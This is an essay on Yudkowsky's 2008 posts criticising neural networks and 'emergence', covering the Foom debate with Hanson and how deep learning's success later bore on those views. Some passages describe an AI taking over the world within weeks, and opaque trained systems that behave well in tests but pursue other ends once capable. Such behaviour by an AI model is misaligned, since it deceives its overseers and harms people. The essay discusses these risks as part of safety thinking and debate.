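# Yudkowsky's 2008 criticism of neural networks and emergence, and how it was later judged

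## The two posts and the neural networks of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published "Logical or Connectionist AI?" and "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 17 November and 7 December 2008. In both posts he attacked the hope that a machine will become intelligent if its builders make it brain-like enough or big enough, without knowing how intelligence works. His main example was the neural network, a program of connected units whose numerical weights a training procedure adjusts on data. Neural networks have since become the standard way to build AI, and their builders still cannot explain in any detail how a trained one reaches its answers. Readers therefore disagree about whether the posts were a bad forecast or an early warning. Bouchard (2023) was still raising the matter fifteen years later in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky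 change his mind about neural networks?*, posted on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humans, and he thought its builders would first need a theory of intelligence. He had been working on one for years. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided the mind into specialised, interdependent processes on five levels, from code and the senses up to deliberation. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, he had already rejected both of the field's traditional camps as "flat wrong" and insisted that people would have to program thought by hand.

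The posts appeared during the Foom debate, an exchange on the same blog between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. "Foom" refers to an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view, a single AI might go from unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Hanson expected many developers to advance more or less together, mostly by accumulating and sharing content, the many small details that a system needs. He suspected that the whole dispute came down to how much AI depends on architecture, meaning a system's basic design, and how fast anyone could find new insights about it. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the exchange in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" is chapter 45. "Logical or Connectionist AI?" is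 not a chapter, although it was posted five days after the book's opening post and chapter 45 links to it. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, summarised the post's claim as being that logical and connectionist AI are just two of many possible designs.

### Symbols, networks and the XOR problem

People now call the "logical" side of that pair "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. These systems manipulate symbols by explicit logical rules. A program given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", for example, derives "Socrates is mortal". The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the field's dominant methods from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. Commercial interest peaked in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human experts.

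Connectionists try to produce intelligence with networks of simple units that learn. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, traces the name to a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard, but the idea is older. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought connectionism and symbolic AI approached the problem from opposite ends. A symbolic researcher takes a task, such as playing a game, and breaks it into parts until each is simple enough to program. A connectionist starts with something like a simplified brain cell and looks for ways to wire many of them together. Minsky (1990) judged in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that neither approach had got very far, because the networks learned a bit but showed few signs of becoming smart, and the symbolic systems had no common sense. He wanted researchers to combine them.

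The first famous neural network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. His Mark I machine, as Haigh describes it, had a crude 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Each output unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and gives a 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's training procedure checks the unit's answer on an example and, if the answer is wrong, shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made it right.

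This works only if a straight line can separate the examples that should make the unit fire from those that should not (with more than two inputs, a flat plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). The standard counterexample is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs x1 and x2, the weights w1 and w2, and the threshold t. The unit fires when w1·x1 + w2·x2 > t, so the four cases of XOR demand the following:

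- For inputs 0 and 0 the unit must stay silent, so t ≥ 0.
- For 1 and 0 it must fire, so w1 > t.
- For 0 and 1 it must fire, so w2 > t.
- For 1 and 1 it must stay silent, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights can therefore meet all the conditions, so more training cannot help.

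A layer of "hidden" units between input and output removes the problem. One hidden unit, h1, fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, so it detects whether at least one input is on. Another, h2, fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, so it detects whether both are on. The output unit fires when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
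| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extra layer helps because the hidden units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If they only passed on weighted sums, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum and fail as before.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert described the perceptron's limits in a book. According to a Lehigh University library exhibit note, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, their critique made neural networks unpopular for a time. XOR was the smallest of the difficulties. A commenter under "Logical or Connectionist AI?" raised a harder one, telling whether a picture shows one connected object or several. The commenter suspected, without proof, that a network with no loops would need about as many layers as the image has points. Yudkowsky answered that he would not be very surprised if neural networks failed at this, since most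 detect local features and connectedness is a global property.

But the weights in the table above came from a person who already understood XOR. Getting a network to find such weights for itself was much harder, because the training examples give the right answer for the output unit and say nothing about what a hidden unit ought to do. Backpropagation is the method that solved this. It computes how much each weight contributed to an error, so that every weight can move a little in the direction that reduces it. First the designer replaces the sudden jump of the threshold with a smooth curve f, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Then the method measures the error E at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus. For the weight w_ij that carries input x_i to hidden unit j, it gives

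∂E/∂w_ij = x_i · f′(a_j) · Σ_k w_jk · δ_k

Here a_j is the total input to unit j, w_jk is the weight from j to unit k in the next layer, and δ_k is the rate at which the error changes with k's total input. The method runs backwards so that δ_k is already known when it reaches j. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction opposite to the error's derivative with respect to that weight, and repeats with the next example.

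Yudkowsky explained all this in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" and found it almost embarrassingly simple in retrospect. He counted seventeen years from the perceptron to backpropagation (1957 to 1974). Without hindsight, he would have guessed that the step took a few hours or days. Most researchers learned of the method only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented it in *Nature* in 1986.

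### What neural networks could do in 2008

The main thing neural networks could do in 2008 was read digits. Bell Labs began work on handwritten ZIP codes in the mid-1980s, and in 1996 the company NCR built the resulting technology into its commercial check-reading machines. Ten years later, research at the frontier was still largely about digits. In 2006 Hinton's group at Toronto reported on a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, which they tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. It got 1.25 percent of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The best ordinary backpropagation networks not specially tailored to the task got 1.5 percent wrong. Support vector machines, a rival statistical method and the main competitor, got 1.4 percent wrong, or about fifteen more digits than the Toronto network.

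Hinton was open about why progress had been slow. Backpropagation needed labelled examples, and he wrote in *Learning multiple layers of representation* (2007) that it "did not work well in deep networks". The abstract of his Google talk on 29 November 2007, *The Next Generation of Neural Networks* (Google Tech Talks, 2007), describes the results since the 1980s as disappointing because there had never been enough labelled data and learning in networks with many layers was much too slow. He proposed training one layer at a time and having the network first learn to generate data like the data it saw, which takes no labels.

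One listener, who had lost all interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s, called the talk brilliant in the blog post *Geoffrey Hinton on the next generation of NNets* (2007). The post describes a demonstration in which Hinton fixed the model's output at "2" and watched what the rest of the network did, as if asking it to think of the digit. Hinton also showed a model that finds related documents, and some of his group had done well with similar models in Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings. Other researchers were more guarded. A group that ran harder comparisons in 2007 noted that people had so far tried the deep models only on relatively simple problems, for which many other methods already gave reasonable results.

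Neural networks had been out of fashion in the field for years. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" or "Bayesian networks" (which represent knowledge as linked probabilities) were more likely to be. The first edition of the period's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had given neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

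In a 2023 reply to Bouchard, the essayist Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, described how neural networks had looked to an outsider in 2008. Gwern recalled that they were "astonishingly unimpressive" and seemed a colossally long way from mattering, and that even the most enthusiastic laboratories had done little more than win contests on handwritten digits. Gwern was writing fifteen years later and in Yudkowsky's defence, but had been interested in neural networks at the time and had thought the argument from the human brain obviously correct. Another reader replied that Hinton's Google talk had felt like the first qualitative leap in decades.

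Historians support Gwern on how the field regarded neural networks, but less on what the networks could do. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, write that the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" connectionist work, and Haigh says that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, counts Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among "a small group" who remained committed to the approach by the early 2000s. But Haigh also describes the check readers, and the document search and film predictions went beyond digit contests. A fair reading is that networks in 2008 were useful in a few narrow areas and that very few specialists expected them to go much further.

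"Logical or Connectionist AI?" is easy to misread today because it treats neural networks as the fashionable choice. They probably were fashionable among the laypeople who asked Yudkowsky whether he built "neural networks or expert systems". He was mocking a popular reputation that neural networks had already lost among most machine learning researchers.

### After 2008

The prospects of neural networks soon improved. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer applying them to speech at Microsoft, and within months they had matched a system that the company had worked on for over a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the ImageNet image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a deep network running on graphics chips, which provided cheap parallel computation. AlexNet easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years, and investment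 grew rapidly. Researchers used the name deep learning for this approach of training networks with many layers on large amounts of data and computing power.

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design based on "attention", which lets the network weigh how relevant each part of a text is to the others. OpenAI used this design for GPT-3, a language model it announced in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that its abilities kept growing with its size, which surprised most observers, including Gwern.

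By 2024 most systems that companies sold as AI were trained neural networks, as Haigh observed. The strongest public models in late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are also trained neural networks.

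## What the posts argued

In these two posts and the ones around them, Yudkowsky made four claims that people often run together:

1. The failure of logical AI is no evidence that neural networks will succeed.
2. A network's resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect intelligence from it.
3. Ignorance of how a system works cannot be what makes it work, and hopes that people hold without that insight are unjustified.
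4. If nobody understands an AI, nobody has grounds for predicting that it will turn out well.

Read strictly, none of the four arguments implies that neural networks will fail. But in places Yudkowsky claimed more than his arguments supported, and those claims matter for judging him.

### The failure of logical AI

"Logical or Connectionist AI?" is mostly about a sales pitch. Logical systems have failed to produce real intelligence, the pitch goes, so intelligence isn't logical, and researchers should build from the bottom up with neural networks. Yudkowsky called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, because the same template will sell anything:

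- Every AI so far has failed to become truly intelligent.
- Every AI so far has lacked delicious lemon glazing.
- Therefore an AI with delicious lemon glazing will work.

The pitch sounds persuasive only if the listener believes there are exactly two options, so that each failure of one counts in favour of the other. Nobody would accept "AI technique #420" just because #283 had failed, since someone might ask about #59,832. The Alignment Forum lists the post in a series with an earlier one, "Selling Nonapples", which argues that rejecting one approach is not yet a plan for an alternative.

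Yudkowsky offered three systems that fit neither camp. The first was Bayesian networks, which are parallel, distributed and probabilistic, as neural networks are supposed to be, but which mathematicians can prove correct from the axioms of probability. The second was a robot he had seen in a video, which learned to run in about a minute. It used a biologically inspired network of some twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and its builders knew exactly how it worked. The third was Google's translation program. Someone at a conference had told him it was a triumph for the messy side of AI, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky thought this mattered no more than the fact that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played chess poorly. As far as he knew, the translator ran on well-understood Bayesian algorithms. Peter Norvig of Google, also at the conference,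 told him that the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it.

The history of neural networks gives Yudkowsky some further support, because this supposed opposite of logical AI began as a way of doing logic. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neural network in 1943 by treating each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off.

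One commenter who remembered the 1980s agreed with Yudkowsky on the technical specifics but defended the two-way division between logic and neural networks. The commenter argued that for many people "neural networks" had meant continuous mathematics, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. AI researchers of the time did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want it in their papers, so the division described a real change of culture. That seems right as history, but it doesn't justify the sales pitch for neural networks.

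Yudkowsky overstated his case when he wrote that a thousand failed logical systems were not "even suggestive evidence" against the logical approach, since repeated failure is normally some evidence. He compared the failures to a computer stopping when someone pulls out the power cord, which is no evidence about its processor. Suppose that someone gives logic a 40 percent chance of being the right route, neural networks 10 percent and everything else 50 percent, and then rules out logic. The remaining chances must again add up to 100 percent, so neural networks rise to about 17 percent (10/60) and everything else to about 83 percent. The failure of logic helps neural networks a little, but it helps every other candidate in the same proportion. A full accounting would also lower the chance given to neural networks because, by Yudkowsky's count, they had themselves gone thirty years without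 producing real AI.

Yudkowsky believed that GOFAI would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He said he based this on his own view of intelligence, not on GOFAI's track record. He made no such prediction about neural networks in that post.

### Resemblance to the brain

Many people had a more direct reason for hope, which was that brains are networks of neurons and brains are intelligent. Yudkowsky had attacked this reasoning in June 2008 in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, and he did so again in *Failure by Analogy*, which he posted a day after "Logical or Connectionist AI?". He described the mistake as wanting some property, finding a thing that has it, building something else that shares a feature or two with that thing, and expecting the new thing to have the property too. In his account, the builder can give no reason to expect this other than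 the resemblance.

Yudkowsky thought neural networks shared few features with brains. He argued that an ordinary backpropagation network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that earthworms have neurons too. He also suggested that neurons may not be the important part. Evolution cannot go back and choose better materials, so brains may work well because selection refined their design over a long time, despite what they are made of.

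Yudkowsky's model of good reasoning was the Wright brothers. They looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention any. They could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird that wings hold the machine up by pushing air downward. By contrast, someone who wants to buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second cannot justify that number without pointing to the brain.

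Hanson objected in a comment on the June post that a similarity that looks superficial to one person may be causal to someone with better abstractions. Readers of *Failure by Analogy* added that analogies are good for generating guesses, provided someone then checks them. Yudkowsky had already allowed this for mathematics, where a proof can confirm what an analogy suggested. The same defence applies to at least some neural network researchers. If they borrow an idea from the brain, train a network and measure its errors on new examples, they are relying on the measurement rather than on the network's resemblance to the brain. Such a test shows that the network works, though not why, whereas the alchemist with a lump of yellow lead had no successful test of any kind.

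Another reader called the whole criticism a strawman and asked which researchers expected intelligence from a vat of simulated neurons. Yudkowsky named Artificial Development, a company that had received millions of dollars in funding, and said that such thinking had been quite popular in the 1980s. He said he had "nothing but respect" for people who knew that gradient descent (adjusting weights to reduce error, which backpropagation makes possible) was "not magic" and was good for some things but not others. The reader accepted his answer.

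The argument so far is hard to fault, but in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* Yudkowsky also made a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from it. He wrote that one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope for it to walk as build a neural network and expect it to think, unless the network was as similar to human brains as they are to one another. Even if resembling the brain is no reason to expect a network to think, that doesn't give us a reason to expect it to fail.

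In the comments under "Logical or Connectionist AI?", the person who raised the problem of connected objects signed as Marvin Minsky. This commenter thought Yudkowsky had fallen for "propaganda" by suggesting that backpropagation answered *Perceptrons*. Networks could learn which films a person would like, the commenter wrote, but not whether two things in a picture share certain features. The commenter also complained that physicists win Nobel Prizes for showing that a popular theory fails, while connectionists whose network fails keep quiet, perhaps for fear of losing their investors. The real Minsky made a similar complaint in an interview for the archive Web of Stories, where he blamed a "false rumor" for the lack of progress in understanding the limits of networks with many layers but no loops.

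Yudkowsky answered that he had never said backpropagation invalidated the book, and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." He was telling a critic of neural networks that he did not support them either, but he presented this as his general view, so it's fair to count the remark as evidence that he expected little from them.

### Building what nobody understands

"Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and a man with no technical background. Yudkowsky said he had also had parts of this conversation with professionals. The man asks whether Yudkowsky uses neural networks, and he answers, "I think emphatically not." The man replies that they are wonderful because they solve problems and we have no idea how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it cannot be what makes the network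 perform well. The man then suggests that intelligence is too hard to understand and that people will have to build it without understanding it, perhaps by copying the brain neuron by neuron. He is aghast to learn that Yudkowsky wants to understand intelligence.

Yudkowsky is right that ignorance doesn't make anything work. But the man may have meant the more sensible point that neural networks are useful because they can solve problems their builders don't know how to solve. For example, a network could read a handwritten 2 without anyone having to define what makes it a 2. Yudkowsky doesn't address that advantage in his answer.

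He went on to list five recipes for building AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Calculate how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait until the Internet is so huge and complex that intelligence emerges from it. (Yudkowsky said that half of his interviewers asked about this.)
3. Enter an enormous number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
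4. Scan the brain in enough detail to duplicate its parts.
5. Collect enough computing power to evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved us.

He granted that duplicating the brain and simulating evolution would both work eventually, although evolution might take a Moon-sized computer and a quintillion simulated planets. He made no such concession for the other three. The difference makes sense because an exact enough copy keeps whatever makes the brain work, even if nobody knows what that is, and selection keeps whatever performs well.

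The concession weakens his argument somewhat. If blind selection can produce a mind that nobody understands, then understanding is not strictly necessary, and the remaining dispute is about the resources needed to succeed without it. Like evolution, training a neural network keeps what performs well, but it uses the slope of the error to find improvements that evolution has to find by chance. Yudkowsky had explained that advantage three weeks earlier, but in the December post he did not consider whether it might make a blind search practical.

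His main complaint was about the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence. He knew someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as anybody paid, and he compared this to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". He thought people who don't understand intelligence mistake their own confusion for knowledge that the problem is intractable. Stars, chemistry and life all seemed mysterious once, and the work became much easier after scientists gained insight. He criticised both traditional camps for failing to explain how their methods would produce intelligence. Connectionists had spent years cataloguing the flaws of GOFAI without asking its builders to explain, step by step, how their deductions would add up to intelligence, because the connectionists could not have answered the same question about their own networks.

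It is unclear how much understanding Yudkowsky was asking for. He was content with Google's translator because its designers understood the algorithm, even though they knew no Arabic. By that standard, the designers of a neural network also understand it, and Yudkowsky himself could describe one in a sentence. But he wanted neural network researchers to explain the cognitive operations that lead to intelligence, which they could not do.

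Hanson replied that insight is valuable but that "some systems can just be a mass of details", which people can master only by mastering the details. He added that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time. Minsky had been sceptical of compact explanations well before this. He began the abstract of *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* by observing that a scientific education conditions people to expect a simple explanation for everything, including intelligence.

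In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) also criticized learning from scratch, calling it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't do roughly that. Hanson replied that babies are born with genetic information about what sort of patterns to attend to. Yudkowsky then said that he imagined an AI working in much the same way, with even less information built in at the start, as long as it had essentials such as updating on evidence. He had more faith than Hanson in a machine that learns for itself, but he rejected building one without a theory.

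Other readers thought Yudkowsky was criticizing outdated ideas. Harris (2008) called his reactions fair but said the research community had outgrown most of these ideas. According to Harris, projects to collect common-sense facts had always been marginal, and serious researchers now worked directly on statistical learning instead of calling it neural networks. Harris urged him to look at the best current work, such as Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun's robotics research at Stanford.

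One reader objected more bluntly in *SEQ RERUN: Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2012), a LessWrong thread that reran the post. "You can build things you don't understand," the reader wrote, pointing out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. The reader was answering a summary from the LessWrong wiki, according to which anyone who wants to make progress has to truly understand what they are making. Yudkowsky himself had made a milder claim, calling the belief in building AI without exact understanding "not necessarily false". The objection therefore refutes the summary, but it counts against the post only to the extent that Yudkowsky expected such methods to be hopelessly slow.

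### Emergence

Two of the five recipes rely on intelligence "emerging" from something large. Yudkowsky had already criticised that word in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, as when a physicist says that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, but he objected to offering "emergence" itself as the explanation. He argued that the usual definition (high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level parts), taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, and that learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't help anyone make new predictions about any mind. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

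One reader answered that the word "emergent" is useful because it says what a property emerges from, which narrows the question to how, without pretending to be a complete answer. Another pointed out that chemistry follows from the Schrödinger equation, even though people can barely calculate anything useful that way. "Emergent" then shows where the gap is, which "magic" does not. When a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed, but said that their absence was emergent too and that this was exactly the problem. A participant in the discussion of *Is Emergence Magic?* (2025) complained that Yudkowsky had picked on confused people and ignored the idea's leading proponents.

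I think the defenders are right about description and Yudkowsky is right about engineering.

 

Yudkowsky argued that the claim "intelligence emerges from neurons" rules out a separate soul and gives scientists a reason to study neurons. But it doesn't help anyone build an intelligent system, because it doesn't specify which arrangements of neurons are intelligent. The hope that the Internet will become intelligent relies on the same claim, with the Internet in place of neurons.

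The word "emergent" has since acquired a more precise use. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was one of their examples. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns credit only when the whole answer is right, its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent, which looks like a sudden leap even though the skill improved gradually. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave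 partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring.

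This dispute answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint, because calling an ability "emergent" in this sense is a claim that experiments can contradict. He said the word was never used to make such a claim. But the claim is about the shape of a curve, and it doesn't explain how a network learns to add numbers. Anyone who cites emergence as the reason a larger model will acquire a particular ability is still giving the kind of explanation he criticised.

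### Predicting a good outcome

Yudkowsky also told the man in the dialogue that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict "any kind of positive outcome". For all they knew, he said, it would go out and slaughter orphans.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the longer version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that neural networks are opaque, because the user has no idea how they make decisions, and that this can't easily be changed. He also wrote that programs produced by simulated evolution usually do what their makers ask under test conditions, but may also do something else on the side. Friendly AI, as he conceived it, would have to rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal, and he thought neither technique was suited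 to that. He also argued that Friendliness could not be invented at the last minute and added to a finished design. His nightmare scenario was a world with mature, powerful techniques that combine into an unfriendly AI but can't be used to build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work.

This argument holds even if neural networks are powerful, and is most worrying in that case. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same passage that they had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades". His remark about the seventeen years between the perceptron and backpropagation served the same purpose. If an idea as simple as backpropagation took that long, he argued, people who thought AI was thirty years away had no excuse for putting off the theory of Friendliness.

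The chapter is slightly at odds with "Logical or Connectionist AI?", where Yudkowsky called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logical system because it does more of the real cognitive work on a chip where he could look at it. The statements are compatible if the chapter is about what a network has learned and the post is about whether its parts can be inspected, since anyone can read every weight in a network and still not know what the weights accomplish together.

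People can also sometimes predict that a system they don't understand will work well. Banks relied on NCR's check readers because the machines had done well on other checks, and people have worked with horses for thousands of years without a theory of the horse's brain. Hanson used horses and pit bulls as examples in his reply on 7 December. He expected developers to test their systems for ways they might hurt people and to carry insurance against the damage. He also identified the assumption behind the disagreement, which was Yudkowsky's belief that an AI's values while it is weak are a poor guide to its values once it is strong. If that is true, good test results are weak evidence about how a system will behave once it becomes far more capable, and its builders would need another way to predict what it will do.

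## Whether the success of deep learning refuted the posts

Yudkowsky gave no date or probability for neural networks in either post, so readers have to work out what he expected before they can judge whether he was right. They have argued about this for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, mostly quoting the same few passages.

### What Yudkowsky expected

The harshest passage comes from "The 'Outside the Box' Box", a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky used neural networks as his example of an unoriginal idea that people mistake for a daring one. He wrote that everyone outside the field had thought of them for three decades as the brilliant new alternative to logical AI. He added, "Still no general intelligence," and joked about aging hippies.

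One critic grouped this passage with the "no fan of neurons" remark and the voodoo doll comparison, and asked how likely each would be from someone who expected neural networks to work, compared with someone who didn't. The critic also listed a line from *Failure by Analogy* in which a builder announces that intelligence will now emerge from his massively parallel network. "And nothing happens," Yudkowsky wrote. "Why should it?" This is the closest he came to a prediction, because he described the result as well as the flaw in the builder's reasoning.

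A defender replied that Yudkowsky was mocking people with shallow reasons, and that "Logical or Connectionist AI?" includes an enthusiastic description of a robot that ran on a neural network. The defender also argued that the networks of 2007 did not point to today's. To build AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, DeepMind had to find the right network design and buy computers fast enough to train it. The defender said that if the popular slogan had been "we need faster computers", it would look pretty good now.

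Yudkowsky liked the robot because its builders understood it, so it doesn't help the defence much. As for the slogan, another reader pointed out that faster computers were always part of the popular view. Anyone who thinks neural networks are like brains will expect them to show human-like abilities once they are about as large as a human brain. Enthusiasts in 2008 were betting on a direction of research and didn't believe that the existing networks were already intelligent. The defender eventually agreed that the passages count against Yudkowsky's judgment of what would work, though not necessarily of what would be safe.

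But the critic's comparison leaves out the possibility that Yudkowsky had no firm view and simply disliked the arguments. In the December dialogue, for example, he never disputed the man's statement that neural networks solve problems. In the discussion that Bouchard started, Gwern wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky mainly objected that they would be extremely difficult to make safe, and he was wrong about timing, as was nearly everyone else who looked at them. An employee of Yudkowsky's institute went further in 2025 and wrote that Yudkowsky's views had never depended on the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning. A reader answered that people who reason about future machines need to predict what those machines will be like, so a poor record of such predictions still matters.

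A few defenders have suggested that Yudkowsky might have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet for safety's sake. The critic reasonably replied that someone with that worry would do better to avoid the subject than to mock it in public. Yudkowsky could also have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, a short code computed from a text that lets its writer prove later what the text said. Without evidence of that kind, there's no reason to credit him with the prediction.

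Yudkowsky most likely thought that ordinary neural networks could lead to general intelligence before anyone had a theory of it, but probably wouldn't. That expectation has held up poorly. In another piece from 2007, a parable about people trying to build calculators without understanding arithmetic, one of the misguided experts proposes training neural networks to do sums without anyone ever knowing how they do it. Yudkowsky meant the proposal to be absurd, but it fairly describes how language models later learned arithmetic.

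### The five recipes

The list of recipes in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" is easier to judge. The Internet has not become intelligent, although it has supplied much of the text on which developers train language models. Nobody has yet built an AI by copying a brain or rerunning evolution, the two methods Yudkowsky said would eventually work. The remaining recipes are common-sense facts and brain-sized computers.

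Cyc was an attempt to type in common sense. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. His staff therefore entered facts by hand as logical relations. For example, "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link between the entries for Bob and engineer, and an inference engine reasons from millions of such links. Hanson thought this was promising. He praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of the knowledge base and expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought.

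Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew next to nothing about the world. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but its other entries had seemed to be about things like engineers only because their readers knew English.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, readily agrees with him, because modern systems don't need Cyc's knowledge and machine learning surpasses it at almost everything. By 2011 Hanson himself acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. Cyc still has customers, and people can audit its conclusions in a way they can't audit a neural network's.

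Lenat's premise has held up better than his method, though. Language models depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, but they learn it from text, without anyone entering it fact by fact. They also pass a version of Yudkowsky's test, because they receive each word or piece of a word as an arbitrary number and have to learn from examples how the numbers relate.

### Running a network and training one

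The recipe closest to what happened is running the best neural network algorithms on a supercomputer as fast as the brain. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, but he did not say outright that it would fail.

One reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that "running neural network algorithms" could mean two things. It could mean putting an input through a network with fixed weights, as in the XOR example, where a person had chosen every weight. It could also mean training the network, which repeatedly changes the weights and may leave the network carrying out procedures that nobody wrote. The reader thought Yudkowsky was predicting failure only for a huge network with a fixed algorithm. If so, he was right, because a network with random weights is useless at any size.

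This reading of the post is doubtful, because the standard neural network algorithm in 2008 was a training algorithm, and Yudkowsky had explained it to the same audience three weeks earlier. But the distinction helps explain why the recipe worked. Programmers write a fairly short program that sets out the network's design and the training procedure, and training determines the rest. The reader added that the training procedure has no understanding of intelligence built into it and needs a huge amount of data and compute (the calculation used to train or run an AI system). That fits Yudkowsky's view that building something without understanding it is inefficient.

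A rough calculation gives an idea of how inefficient. Suppose that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training a large model takes 10²⁶ operations in total. Both figures are round assumptions, and estimates for the brain vary enormously. The training run then equals

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years of brain-time.

A person takes about 20 years to grow up, so the run uses roughly 160 times as much calculation as a brain does in that time. The computer in Yudkowsky's recipe, which only matches the brain, would need 3,200 years to do the run. To finish in a month, it would have to be about 39,000 times faster. These results depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed, however. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the run equals only 32 years of brain-time, and at 10¹³ it equals 320,000 years.

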